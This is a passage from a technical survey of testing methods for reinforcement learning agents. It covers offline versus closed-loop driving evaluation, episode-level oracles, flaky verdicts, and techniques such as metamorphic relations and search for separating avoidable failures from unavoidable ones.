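Errors tend to come in bursts. Suppose the same 0.1 percent error rate comes from bursts of 30 wrong actions in a row, as when a network misreads a bend for three seconds. A 300-step episode still contains 0.3 errors on average, so only about one episode in 100 contains a burst. If every burst is fatal, 1 percent of episodes fail. That is far below the 26 percent for separate fatal errors, but more than three times the rate for an agent that recovers from 99 percent of separate errors. An agent that recovers from isolated errors may still fail when they come in a burst.

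The error rate also changes during the episode. Using a single value of p assumes that the agent is as reliable after a mistake as before it. But the model that Gao and colleagues measured made at least four times as many errors in states it had reached itself as in states the human had reached. The recovery rate also changes, for example between a straight road and a junction.

Finally, an average can hide differences between starting configurations. A failure rate of 0.3 percent might mean that every start carries a small risk, or that three starts in 1,000 always lead to failure and the others never do. In the first case, a tester could find the failure by repeating any start often enough. In the second, repetition doesn't help, so the tester has to find the bad starts.

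### Does offline accuracy predict good driving?

Agents with fewer wrong outputs may still fail less often in practice. The best evidence on this comes from self-driving research. In offline, or open-loop, evaluation, a model receives recorded images and the tester compares its outputs with what the recorded driver did. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and each action affects the next image. Most of the models in these studies learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The comparison is still relevant because these models are also policies acting in a loop, but the correlations between offline and closed-loop results may differ for agents trained on states that their own actions led to.

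In an early systematic comparison, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 driving models in CARLA, tested each one at several stages of training, and compared its steering error with its success rate at reaching destinations in an unfamiliar town. The correlation between mean squared steering error and success had an absolute value of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. This may understate the correlation, because they left out the half of the models with the worst offline scores, and correlations tend to be weaker among similar models. Two models had similar offline errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of its trials.

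The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added test images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right, which show roughly what a car sees when it is pointing the wrong way. This fits the idea that the main weakness of offline tests is the lack of states that follow a mistake. That idea fits less well with their finding that adding up the errors over several consecutive steps, which should capture a lasting bias, did not improve the correlation.

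Ul Haq and colleagues ran three steering networks on 90 simulated scenarios, once offline and once in closed loop, with the network controlling the car, and compared the results for each scenario. A network passed offline if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and passed in closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

| Network | Failed in closed loop after passing offline | Failed in closed loop after failing offline |
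|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 40 of 53 scenarios | 36 of 37 |
| Chauffeur | 57 of 75 | 15 of 15 |
| Komanda | 53 of 66 | 23 of 24 |

A large average error offline reliably predicted failure in closed loop. In the only two scenarios where a network failed offline but passed in closed loop, it came close to failing, and the road was too short for the car to drift further. At least three-quarters of the scenarios with a small average error also ended in failure, so a small error meant little. However, these networks drove poorly in the simulator, failing at least 80 percent of all scenarios. With better drivers, an offline pass would presumably be right more often. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for rules, based on features such as weather and road shape, for when to trust the offline result. No rule that predicted agreement between the offline and closed-loop results was right more than 71 percent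 of the time.

More recent work has confirmed that simple offline errors are poor predictors of driving performance. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of a newer driving model on longer and busier routes in CARLA. It included two measures that Codevilla and colleagues had recommended over squared error and that had correlations of about 0.65 in their study. One counts how often the model confuses left, right and straight ahead, and the other counts errors that are large relative to the correct steering angle. Their correlations with driving score, which combines distance covered with penalties for infractions, were only 0.22 and 0.56.

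Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on images where the model was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its output varied. They optimised some of the weights in the formula, so the correlation may be lower for models not used in the tuning.

Wang and colleagues compared published results for models that had both offline and closed-loop scores. Across seven models, the distance between the planned path and the human's path did not predict the driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in their table give −0.14. A useful measure of error would have a correlation close to −1. A different offline score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, predicted the driving score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models.

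This is weaker evidence for offline testing than it looks, because NAVSIM scores a very short simulated episode instead of comparing an output with a correct answer. It takes the model's plan for the next four seconds and simulates a car following it, while other vehicles repeat their recorded movements without reacting. The score depends on whether the car hits anything, whether it stays on the road and how far it gets. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) similarly reports that errors in the path resulting from a series of commands track success more closely than errors in the separate commands.

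The correlation of 0.90 is also fragile because it is based on only eight models. Aich and colleagues found that, in CARLA, the NAVSIM score predicted driving less well than their own measure did. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which offline loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship within one family of models, but not across families. A developer comparing two versions of the same model may therefore learn more from an offline score than someone choosing between unrelated models.

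Gao and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark of turns shows how large the gap can still be. They started four leading models from recorded moments at turns and checked each model's plan for the next four seconds. Between 86 and 95 percent of the plans succeeded. When the same models drove through turns in closed loop, they completed between 9 and 68 percent, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100 percent of the turns. In nine out of ten failed turns, the car hit no other vehicle, and most often it left the road or hit something beside it.

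Gao and colleagues then corrected the model's plans during 71 turns it had previously failed. Before the car followed each plan, they rotated it by the angle between the car's heading and the human's path. The typical correction was 0.7 degrees in one simulator and 1.8 degrees in another. With these corrections, 36 of the 71 turns finished without incident. Rotations of the same size in a random direction prevented only three failures. The correction requires knowing the human's path, so it can help diagnose failures but not fix the model. About half of these failures therefore depended on errors of a degree or two that persisted in one direction. A tester checking one plan at a time would have had little reason to reject plans with such small errors.

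## Test cases and verdicts for whole episodes

Because single actions are a poor guide to how an episode will end, a tester has to run the episode and judge all of it. This takes two decisions: what to fix before the run, and how to turn the finished trajectory into a pass or a fail. Betten and colleagues write both down compactly. Their test case is a pair, a starting state $s_0$ and a seed $k$, which is a number that determines every random draw the simulator makes. Running a policy π from that pair produces a trajectory τ, and the oracle applies a criterion TC to the trajectory:

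$$\tau = \mathrm{exec}(s_0, k, \pi), \qquad O(s_0, k, \pi) = TC(\tau) \in \{0, 1\},$$

where 0 is a pass and 1 is a failure. The observations that the network receives and the actions it takes are not part of the test case, because the run itself produces them.

### The starting configuration

Testers usually set more than the agent's own position. In the parking task that *DreamTest* uses, a test consists of 24 numbers that specify the target slot, the car's position and heading, and which other slots are full. For a simulated humanoid robot, 47 numbers specify the initial state of its joints. In the DonkeyCar driving task, 24 numbers describe the twelve pieces of a track. The term "starting configuration" covers all of these.

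Sharpening one bend in a DonkeyCar track changes every camera frame that shows the bend, and probably later frames too, because the car will leave the bend differently. The tester doesn't have to create those frames, and each one follows naturally from the last. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) allow only this kind of change. Their test case is the initial configuration of the environment, not the input to the network, and they change nothing after the agent's first action.

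The tester still has to choose how widely the configurations may range. Gymnasium starts the Cart-Pole cart within 0.05 units of the centre, while Lin and colleagues start it anywhere within 0.9 units. A wider range will usually contain more failures, although some may be ones that no policy could have avoided. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) report in *Gimitest* that most simulators' programming interfaces offer no way to set the initial conditions. Their testing tool sets them by modifying the reset command that starts each episode.

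### Why testers leave later steps alone

A tester can alter any picture given to an image classifier, but altering one frame in the middle of an episode breaks the continuity of the run. Suppose a tester replaces frame 50 of a drive with a picture taken a metre further left. The simulator still computes frame 51 from the car's real position, so the agent sees the car jump left and then back, which would not happen in a real drive. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) uses such breaks to detect tampering. Its method predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions, then compares the policy's action for the predicted frame with its action for the frame it received. A large difference suggests that someone has altered the frame.

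Attacks on agents can also require more access than a real attacker would have. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) points out that many agents take several recent frames as one input. Earlier attacks altered all of these frames together, but by the time an attacker has computed the changes, the agent may already have stored clean copies of the older frames. An attack can still be realistic if the attacker prepares a fixed pattern in advance, called a universal perturbation. The same paper tested such patterns, and they completely ruined agents' play in the video game Pong.

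Even a realistic alteration can produce a failure that is hard to interpret. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes an agent that walks across a grid to a goal, following an optimal policy that involves no neural network. An adversary can stop the agent from ever reaching the goal by misreporting its position by one square. The policy has no fault in the ordinary sense, since it chooses the best action for every position, but it is receiving false positions.

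Zolfagharian and colleagues similarly object that adversarial attacks lead to unrealistic episodes and test an agent's robustness instead of whether it meets its requirements. However, their tool, STARLA, also alters states partway through episodes. For a driving agent, they suggest changing the brightness or adding small black rectangles that look like dust on the lens. In Cart-Pole, they slightly change the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle. They justify these changes by pointing out that real sensors are imprecise.

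STARLA also joins pieces of different episodes. If the agent departs from the joined episode during a run, STARLA replaces the state the agent observes with the one from the joined episode. To justify this, the paper reports that the two states had a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94 percent of such cases in Cart-Pole. This is weak evidence that the states were similar, because cosine distance compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores how large the numbers are. For example, a pole leaning by 1 degree and a pole leaning by 10 degrees have a cosine distance of zero if every other number in the state is zero.

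Tests that vary only the starting position and leave later steps alone would miss failures caused by broken sensors or by attacks on what the agent observes. Gross and colleagues describe a spacecraft whose altitude reading is too high, which makes it fire its thrusters too late and crash. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, notes that a false observation can change the agent's actions, future states and return, and that attacking only a few well-chosen frames can do lasting damage.

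A tester can cover some of these cases by including the problem in the configuration. For example, the tester can specify before the run that the altimeter reads 20 metres too high from step 100 onwards, or that a pedestrian steps out at step 50. The agent then faces a consistent world in which something has gone wrong. To test a situation that normally arises late in an episode, the tester can start a new episode there. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* does this with a search program that first solves the task itself. The points where the program had to backtrack are probably dangerous, so the tests put the agent near them to see whether it escapes.

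### Functional failures and reward failures

The criterion TC can take two main forms, and Zolfagharian and colleagues define both. A faulty state is one in which some requirement does not hold, whatever reward the agent has collected. An episode has a functional fault if it contains a faulty state. It has a reward fault if its return is no higher than a threshold θ that the tester has chosen in advance:

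$$R(\tau) \le \theta .$$

Their "faults" are properties of episodes, so the terms "functional failure" and "reward failure" fit better here.

The reward test and the functional test can give conflicting verdicts. In an example from Zolfagharian and colleagues, a driverless car earns more reward the sooner it arrives. A car that drives past a stop sign saves time and earns a higher return than one that stops, so it passes the reward test but fails the functional one. They add that a penalty for unsafe actions may not fix this, because the return can stay acceptable after the penalty. If running the sign saves five seconds and each second is worth a point, then with any penalty below five points the car still earns a higher return by not stopping.

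Their highway example, in which each step above 60 miles per hour earns a point and each slower one costs a point, shows the conflict in both directions. They suggest a threshold of 100. With 20 steps a second, three possible drives would come out like this:

| Drive | Return | Reward verdict | Functional verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mph for ten seconds | 200 | pass | pass |
| 70 mph, then a collision after nine seconds | 180 | pass | fail |
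| 25 mph for ten seconds | −200 | fail | pass |

The collision reduces the return by only the 20 points that the car would have earned in the last second. A return is a sum, so many good steps can make up for one disastrous step, but they cannot do so under a functional verdict.

Most testers therefore look for functional failures. Zolfagharian and colleagues leave reward failures to later work because they consider functional ones more critical. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explicitly excludes reward failures, so a test passes even if the return is below a threshold, as long as nothing catastrophic has happened. What counts as catastrophic depends on the task. Examples are a collision for a car and a fall for a walking robot.

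Functional verdicts depend on which requirement researchers choose, and they choose differently even for the same task. In Cart-Pole, Lin and colleagues treat a fallen pole as a failure, but Zolfagharian and colleagues do not. In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues count a failure when the car has not reached the flag after 200 steps. Zolfagharian and colleagues count a functional failure when the car crosses the left edge of the track, but not when it runs out of time. Failure counts from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

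### Setting a threshold for the return

Judging whether a threshold is reasonable requires knowing what returns are possible. In the highway example, a threshold of 100 is reasonable at 20 steps a second, since the car fails only if it spends at least a quarter of the drive below 60 miles per hour. At ten steps a second, the highest possible return is 100, so even a perfect drive would be a reward failure. A single threshold for all configurations also treats hard and easy starts alike. A car that starts in heavy traffic may earn less than one on an empty road even if it drives better.

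He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, replace the fixed threshold with a comparison between two agents. They first test an agent for crashes and keep the trajectories. They then train a second agent, the challenger, on those recordings and run both agents from the same starts. The test reports a problem if the challenger's return is higher by more than a margin δ:

$$R(\tau_{\text{challenger}}) > R(\tau_{\text{agent}}) + \delta .$$

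This method applies differential testing to whole episodes instead of single outputs, and it adjusts the standard to the difficulty of each starting state. It also gives direct evidence that a better return was possible, at least when the policies and the environment are deterministic, as the method assumes.

The experiments found an average of 2,518 problems in each of five environments, but they all used a margin of zero. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses a point for each step, reaching the flag one step later than the challenger counted as a problem. If two equally good agents each did better from half of the starts, both would appear to have thousands of problems. He, Shi and colleagues also argue that an agent must be close to optimal if the challenger never beats it, but the challenger learned from the agent's own behaviour and may simply be no better. The test also has the stop-sign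 problem because it compares returns. If the challenger ran the sign and the agent stopped, the challenger would get the higher return and the test would report a problem in the agent.

### Time limits and tasks that never end

Gross and colleagues note that Gymnasium separates "truncated" episodes, which ran out of time, from "terminated" ones, which ended for another reason. A pass in a truncated episode means only that the agent had not failed yet when time ran out.

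Suppose a Cart-Pole agent keeps the pole up but lets the cart drift outwards by an average of 0.008 units per step. The cart will leave the track after 300 steps. This episode is a perfect success under the older limit of 200 steps and a failure under the current limit of 500. The limits differ even more for the humanoid robot, which has to stay upright for 300 steps in *DreamTest* and 1,000 in Lin and colleagues' tests. Zolfagharian and colleagues' highway drive stops after ten seconds, so a car that would have hit something in the eleventh second passes.

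A longer limit doesn't remove this problem, because an episode can still fail soon after the new limit. A tester can at least check how the passing episodes ended. A pass is more convincing if the cart was still near the centre than if it was at 2.3 units and moving outwards. The tester can also run a sample of the passing episodes well beyond the limit to see how many fail soon afterwards.

Some tasks have no natural end, so the tester has to divide them into episodes. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026), for example, tests software that assigns lifts to passengers in a building, and one simulation may cover a whole day with thousands of passengers. The length of the episode then largely determines the result. If failures occur at a steady rate of one per 1,000 hours, about 0.1 percent of one-hour episodes will contain a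 failure, but about 2.4 percent of day-long ones will. Verdicts based on a return threshold also depend on episode length, because the sum of rewards keeps changing until the run ends.

For continuing tasks, a rate such as failures per hour or per mile is a better measure, since running longer episodes does not in itself change it. The unit should reflect exposure to danger. Miles are more informative than hours for driving because a parked car accumulates hours with little risk, though the risk still differs between a mile of motorway and a mile of junctions. Dividing a continuing task into short episodes can also hide problems. If a queue for the lifts builds up over a morning, 24 one-hour episodes that each begin with an empty building may never produce it.

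### Graded verdicts

In Cart-Pole, as Lin and colleagues point out, every successful episode earns the same return. An agent that keeps the cart within 0.5 units of the centre for 500 steps earns 500 points, and so does one that lets the cart reach 2.3 units, just short of the limit of 2.4. A pass-or-fail verdict does not distinguish them either, although a tester would want to know that the second agent nearly failed.

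Testers can grade the verdict with temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about time, built from words such as "always", "eventually" and "and". Some versions, including signal temporal logic, give a trajectory a score for each requirement, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the requirement and negative if it does not. The score for "always" is the lowest score at any moment, since one violation breaks the rule. The score for "eventually" is the highest score at any moment, since one success is enough. The score for "and" is the lower of the scores for the two requirements it joins.

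Take a car that must always stay at least 1 metre from other vehicles and must eventually get within 0.5 metres of the centre of a parking slot. Three moments from one episode, in metres, might be:

| Moment | Gap to nearest vehicle | Gap minus 1 | Distance to slot | 0.5 minus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | −5.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

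The "always" part scores 0.4, the lowest number in its column, and the "eventually" part scores 0.2, the highest in its column. The whole requirement scores 0.2, the lower of the two, so the car meets it with a margin of 20 centimetres. If the gap at the second moment had been 0.7 metres, the score would have been −0.3, and the car would have failed even though it parked correctly. For "the cart always stays on the track", the two Cart-Pole episodes would score 1.9 and 0.1.

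Graded verdicts help a tester look for failures, because the tester can see from a score falling from 1.9 to 0.1 that the search is getting closer to one. Mazouni and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Ghosh and colleagues that uses graded verdicts this way. It breaks a safety requirement into parts, estimates how low each part's score could go in untried environments, and tests the environment with the worst prediction. The method still needs a limit on trajectory length, so graded verdicts do not remove the problem of time limits.

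The scores also depend on units. The parking example is simple because both parts are in metres. If the tester added a speed limit, they would have to decide how many kilometres per hour are as serious as one metre, and that choice would affect which part had the lowest score. Because "always" uses only the worst moment, a car that comes close to another vehicle once also gets the same score as one that stays equally close for the whole episode.

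### What testers use in practice

*Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) reviews 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, 57 percent of them from 2023 and 2024. The studies focus on single-agent systems and on safety and robustness. Sunba and colleagues call for more tests of other objectives, such as fairness and generalisation (how well an agent copes with situations unlike those in its training). They consider the field's oracles underdeveloped and say that failure definitions specific to reinforcement learning make faults harder to identify.

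They also criticise the reliance on simple tasks. Lin and colleagues, using figures from the review, list 12 papers that tested agents on Cart-Pole, eight on Mountain Car and only four on the CARLA driving simulator. Simple tasks make the oracle problem look easier than it is. A program can check whether a cart has left a track by comparing two numbers, but checking whether a car drove considerately through a junction is much harder.

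Mazouni and colleagues list three kinds of oracle for finished policies: explicit safety requirements, metamorphic relations and comparison with another system. A metamorphic relation can apply to whole episodes as well as single outputs. In an example from Gross and colleagues, a tester doubles the gravity in a landing task and expects the spacecraft to use more thrust. A spacecraft that uses more thrust but still crashes satisfies this relation, so the tester also needs to check for crashes.

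People also act as oracles. *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation* (2024) describes human judgement as still the mainstream oracle for reinforcement learning programs, and Zhang, Song and colleagues report that testers of reinforcement learning software often ask experts whether it is behaving correctly. Both works cover testing reinforcement learning software in general, including the code that trains agents, so they do not show how often people judge the episodes of a finished policy.

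### When the same start passes and fails

Sunba and colleagues name randomness as another major challenge because it makes fault detection inconsistent. Betten and colleagues define a verdict for each pair of starting state and random seed. Without a fixed seed, the same starting state can pass on one run and fail on the next.

The randomness comes from a different source in each of Valle and colleagues' three test systems. Their lift software uses a randomised search to decide which lift to send. Their wheeled robot runs in a simulator where small differences in calculation and message timing change the outcome. Their robot arm's policy turns random noise into movements. In Cart-Pole, by contrast, nothing is random after the start, so a deterministic policy needs only one run from each starting configuration.

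Estimates of how often verdicts change vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1 to 5 percent of its driving tests were flaky (they gave different results on different runs). Valle and colleagues cite a study of several driving set-ups by Amini and colleagues, which found that 4 to 68 percent of tests were flaky by one of its two definitions, depending on the set-up, and up to 74 percent by the other.

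*DreamTest* reran thousands of configurations from agents' training logs, and the verdict changed for 2.0 percent of them in parking, 7.9 percent for the humanoid and 10.0 percent in DonkeyCar. These percentages are low mainly because most episodes pass both times. The humanoid had failed in 7 percent of its logged episodes, and 439 of those failures, almost six in ten, became passes. Both chance and learning contributed to the changes, since the agents were still training when the logs recorded the first verdicts. But learning alone would normally turn far more failures into passes than the reverse, and 406 of the humanoid's passes became failures.

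When chance matters, the natural verdict for a starting configuration is a probability. For a configuration c and policy π, it is

$$p(c) = P\bigl(TC(\tau) = 1 \mid c, \pi\bigr),$$

which is the share of possible random outcomes that lead to failure. Mazouni and colleagues describe a method called statistical model checking that estimates such probabilities. It simulates many runs, checks each against a requirement, and reports the estimated probability with a measure of its likely error.

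Many testers fix the random seed, which takes little compute and lets a developer replay a failure exactly. Betten and colleagues make the seed part of the test case, and they make random policies deterministic by always taking the most likely action. Lin and colleagues run all their tests under one seed. But the tester then sees only one of the possible outcomes. If a start leads to failure under 20 percent of seeds, a tester who uses one seed has an 80 percent chance of recording a pass, and repeating the test will give the same result. With five different seeds, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 67 percent.

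Fixing the seed is also of limited use for comparing policies, because two policies run with the same seed may still face different conditions. The seed fixes a list of random numbers, but the policy affects which event uses each number. If a new version of a driving agent reaches a junction one step later, the simulator may use a different number to decide which way another car turns, and the two versions then face different traffic. Some sources of randomness, such as the timing of messages between programs, do not depend on the seed.

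Repeated runs measure the probability directly, but they multiply the time testing takes. Valle and colleagues faced this problem when they used delta debugging, which shortens a failing test by removing part of it, such as some of the lift passengers, and checking whether the failure still occurs. With a random system, each check needs many runs. They saved time by trying several removals quickly and repeating runs only where necessary. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because the removed parts had added randomness without contributing to the failure.

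The choice of simulator can affect the verdict. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that failures found in one simulator often cannot be reproduced in others, possibly because of randomness, bugs or timing problems. Fixing the seed or repeating runs in one simulator would not reveal this disagreement.

Running each start under several recorded seeds combines the advantages of both approaches. It gives a rough estimate of the probability of failure, and a developer can still replay each failure if the same seed always reproduces the same run in the simulator. It also keeps starts that fail only in some runs, which a tester might otherwise discard. The 2022 driving study removed such flaky tests from its data, which is reasonable when training a program to predict clear verdicts, but someone deciding whether to use an agent needs to know if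 a start leads to a collision in one run out of five. The tester also has to decide what probability of failure is acceptable, and the limit will be much lower for a collision than for a late arrival.

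## Which failed episodes are the agent's fault

When a classifier labels a picture of a 7 as a 1, the error is always the classifier's, because it could have given the right label. An agent, however, can fail an episode that no policy could have passed. Suppose a test starts a car at 20 metres per second, 15 metres from a fallen tree that blocks the whole road. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so it hits the tree whatever the policy does. The oracle correctly records a failure, but retraining the agent could not prevent the crash.

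Pang and colleagues blame the agent for a crash only if the starting configuration is solvable, meaning that an optimal policy could complete the episode from there without entering a crash state. For most tasks nobody has an optimal policy, so a tester cannot check this condition directly.

### Policy bugs

Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy*, give a more general definition. The tester picks an objective and writes $V^{\pi}(s)$ for how well policy π does on it from state s, and $V^*(s)$ for the best that any policy could do from there. The state is a bug in π if

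$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^*(s)| > 0 .$$

If the objective is 1 for an episode without a failure and 0 otherwise, a bug is an avoidable failure. If the objective is the return, a car that arrives one second later than it could have also has a bug. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that earlier testers of such systems checked only whether the agent failed and assumed that a good system would not fail.

They also worked out that to confirm a bug, the tester has to show that some value better than the agent's is achievable, which amounts to finding a better policy, at least for that one state. An optimistic estimate is not enough, because the true optimum could be worse than the estimate. But such an estimate can show that a failure is not a bug. In the fallen tree example, the braking calculation shows that even the hardest possible braking ends in a crash, so the agent's crash is not a bug.

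### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

If an agent fails a test but passes a harder version of it, the agent has a bug. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) use this idea in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* to apply metamorphic testing, already used on single outputs, to whole episodes. They call one state a relaxation of another if any policy for the harder state could be adapted to do at least as well from the easier one. For example, removing a car from a road is a relaxation if the other cars carry on as before, because the agent can drive as if the car were still there.

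For example, an agent drives on a one-lane road at 25 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. All other cars travel at a steady 15 metres per second. The agent needs two seconds to slow to their speed, and in that time it gains 10 metres on the car in front.

| Cars ahead at the start | What the agent does | Smallest gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 30 m, B at 80 m | brakes at once | 20 m | pass |
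| B at 80 m | brakes when B is 5 m away | 0 m | fail |

On the emptier road the agent brakes too late and runs into B. The crash was avoidable, because the braking that worked on the busier road would have left a 70-metre gap here. The tester has shown this without knowing the best way to drive on either road.

The general argument uses failure probabilities. Let $p_\pi$ be the agent's probability of failure and $p^*$ the lowest that any policy could achieve. If the agent fails more often on the easier configuration, then

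$$p^*(\text{easy}) \le p^*(\text{hard}) \le p_\pi(\text{hard}) < p_\pi(\text{easy}),$$

so some policy does better than the agent on the easier one. The opposite result proves nothing. An agent that passes the easy test and fails the hard one may have faced an unsolvable configuration, and one that fails both escapes the method altogether. For this reason Eniser and colleagues make only small changes. If the easier version is much easier, even a badly flawed agent will probably pass it.

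The method was tested on a two-lane highway, a lunar lander and a two-legged walking robot, with up to 500 changes to each test state. The changes added or removed a car, raised or lowered the ground under the lander, and made the walker's terrain rougher or smoother. The highway task was simple enough to compute exactly which states were bugs. Over eight runs, there were 588.7 such states on average, and the method reported 553.2.

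These totals are close, but the method can still report false bugs because Eniser and colleagues estimated each failure probability from 50 runs. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 20 percent on both the easy configuration and the 500 harder ones. By chance, some of the harder ones will almost certainly show fewer failures than the easy one, and the method will report a bug. The totals could be close because false reports made up for missed bugs. Eniser and colleagues leave a proper statistical test to future work.

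They also used a version that needs less computation, which fixes the random seed and checks whether another policy could have succeeded under that seed. This version found 71.2 of 79.8 such cases on the highway, but it can count bad luck as the agent's fault. Suppose overtaking on the left works 90 percent of the time and overtaking on the right works 60 percent. The agent should choose the left, but under some seeds the left fails and the right would have worked, so the test counts the better choice as a bug. This seems to have been rare in the lander task, where 98 percent of the cases found with a fixed seed were also bugs when the agent ran 50 times.

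A plain count of failures can also be misleading for the lander. Eniser and colleagues searched for a way out of the states where the agent had failed and found that at least half of the failures were unavoidable. This is partly because they started each test from a state reached by taking up to 25 actions from an earlier one. Testing found 22.5 bugs on average when all of those actions were random and 59.1 when the agent's policy chose some of them, presumably because fewer tests then began with the lander already beyond rescue.

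Someone has to decide what counts as easier, which Mazouni and colleagues list as a limitation. In the highway task, removing a car reliably makes driving easier because the other cars never change speed or lane, whereas real drivers would move into the gap. Gross and colleagues used the testing tool Gimitest to apply the method to Cart-Pole, treating a smaller pole angle as easier, and found more than 100 bugs. But that rule can fail. If a pole leans to the right and is swinging quickly to the left, starting it upright instead brings it closer to toppling over on the left. The rule therefore needs a condition on the pole's velocity. Without one, a reported bug might be a start from which no agent could succeed.

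*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) removes the human judgement by deriving the relation from the task. One state is at least as easy as another if every move available in the harder state has a counterpart in the easier one, and the same is true of the states those moves lead to. These oracles found bugs much more quickly than oracles based on search, and using both kinds together almost always worked best. The paper deals with classical planning, where nothing is random and the tester has a complete list of actions and their effects, which a driving simulator does not provide.

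### A solution found by search

A tester can also prove that a task is solvable by solving it, as the search program in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* does. The program tries an action, continues from the resulting state, and goes back to try something else whenever it reaches an unsafe state. In a small worked example, it visits eleven states and backs out of six. The other five form the reference trace, a complete route to the goal. Two of those five are boundary states, to which the search returned to try another action. The agent can still succeed from a boundary state, but a wrong action can take it to a state from which every policy fails.

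If the environment is random, the search has to repeat each action to see what else it might lead to. To see an outcome of probability p with confidence c, it needs

$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

repetitions, or 22 for a 10 percent outcome and 90 percent confidence. That confidence applies to one outcome. If a route has ten actions with one such outcome each, the chance of seeing all ten is only about 35 percent, so the search can miss dangers.

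The experiments tested agents playing the video game Super Mario Bros. Each test replayed the reference actions up to a boundary state and then let the agent play for 40 steps. After 80,000 training episodes each, an agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10 percent of these tests, while one with more moves, including pressing up and down, failed about 38 percent. Extra tests that started slightly before or after the boundary states found failures that the basic tests had missed.

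Every test started on a route that the search had completed using only running and jumping, which all the agents could do. This is good evidence that the failures were avoidable, at least where the game behaves the same way each time. The second agent's 38 percent death rate may not hold in ordinary games, since the agent may seldom reach these places when it plays from the start. The search could also fall into a pit, go back and jump, while a player who cannot yet see the pit has no such chance. The tester therefore still has to check whether the agent could have known to choose the successful route.

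The search took minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a cluster. When search takes this little compute, it is probably the most convincing way to show that an episode can be solved. But people often train an agent because they have no other program that can do the task.

### A better run by another policy

A failure was also avoidable if any other policy succeeds where the agent failed, even if that policy does badly elsewhere. The challenger agents of He and colleagues, which learn from recordings of the agent's own tests, can serve as such policies when the objective is the return. Their follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence about failures. They trained the original agent further on the runs in which the challenger had beaten it, then repeated the tests it had failed. The agent now passed all of them in Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, and failed 74 to 98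 percent fewer in the other three tasks.

Nothing in these tasks is random after the start, so every failure that disappeared must have been avoidable. The result is very different from the lunar lander's, probably because He and colleagues varied only the starting configuration and did not begin tests after a series of random moves. The remaining failures may have been unavoidable, or the improved agent may still have been too weak to avoid them.

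For random environments, He and colleagues run both agents five times from each start and report a problem if the challenger's returns are significantly higher at the 5 percent level. With random wind added to a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, this produced 87.8 reports on average. Two equally good agents would produce a report on nearly 5 percent of starts, so this number should be compared with the number of starts tested. About 1,800 starts would produce as many reports by chance.

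A developer usually already has other policies to compare against. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) uses earlier versions of the policy saved during training. The method can also switch between versions during a run, so an old version that never reaches the goal may still improve the middle of the run. On its own, the method did about as well as the best existing oracles for classical planning, and adding it to them gave the best results. It takes few resources, but versions from one training run may share the same weaknesses.

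All these methods can miss avoidable failures. Finding a better run shows that a failure was avoidable, but when the search finds none, the failure may be unavoidable or the search may have been too weak. A tester can therefore report the number of confirmed bugs as a lower limit on the number of avoidable failures and the total number of failures as an upper limit.

### Which decision was at fault?

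A developer who has confirmed a bug still does not know which action to change. Steinmetz and colleagues define a state as a bug if something goes wrong anywhere later in the run. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. The state 27 steps earlier, when the car turned a corner, is also a bug, although turning the corner may have been sensible.

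Jain and colleagues therefore look for the decision that made the failure possible. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid failure from there regardless of random outcomes. They define a fault as a decision taken in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one. Their program works backwards along a failed run and uses search to decide which states were safe. On a set of planning and control tasks, the most effective search method found at least one fault in 86 percent of failed runs, and almost always exactly one.

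The definition produces much of this result, so it is not strong evidence that failures usually come from a single mistake. Without randomness, an agent can never get from an unsafe state back to a safe one, because a state that allowed this would itself count as safe. A run that starts safely and ends in failure must therefore move from safe to unsafe exactly once. More than one fault is possible only when chance returns the agent to a safe state.

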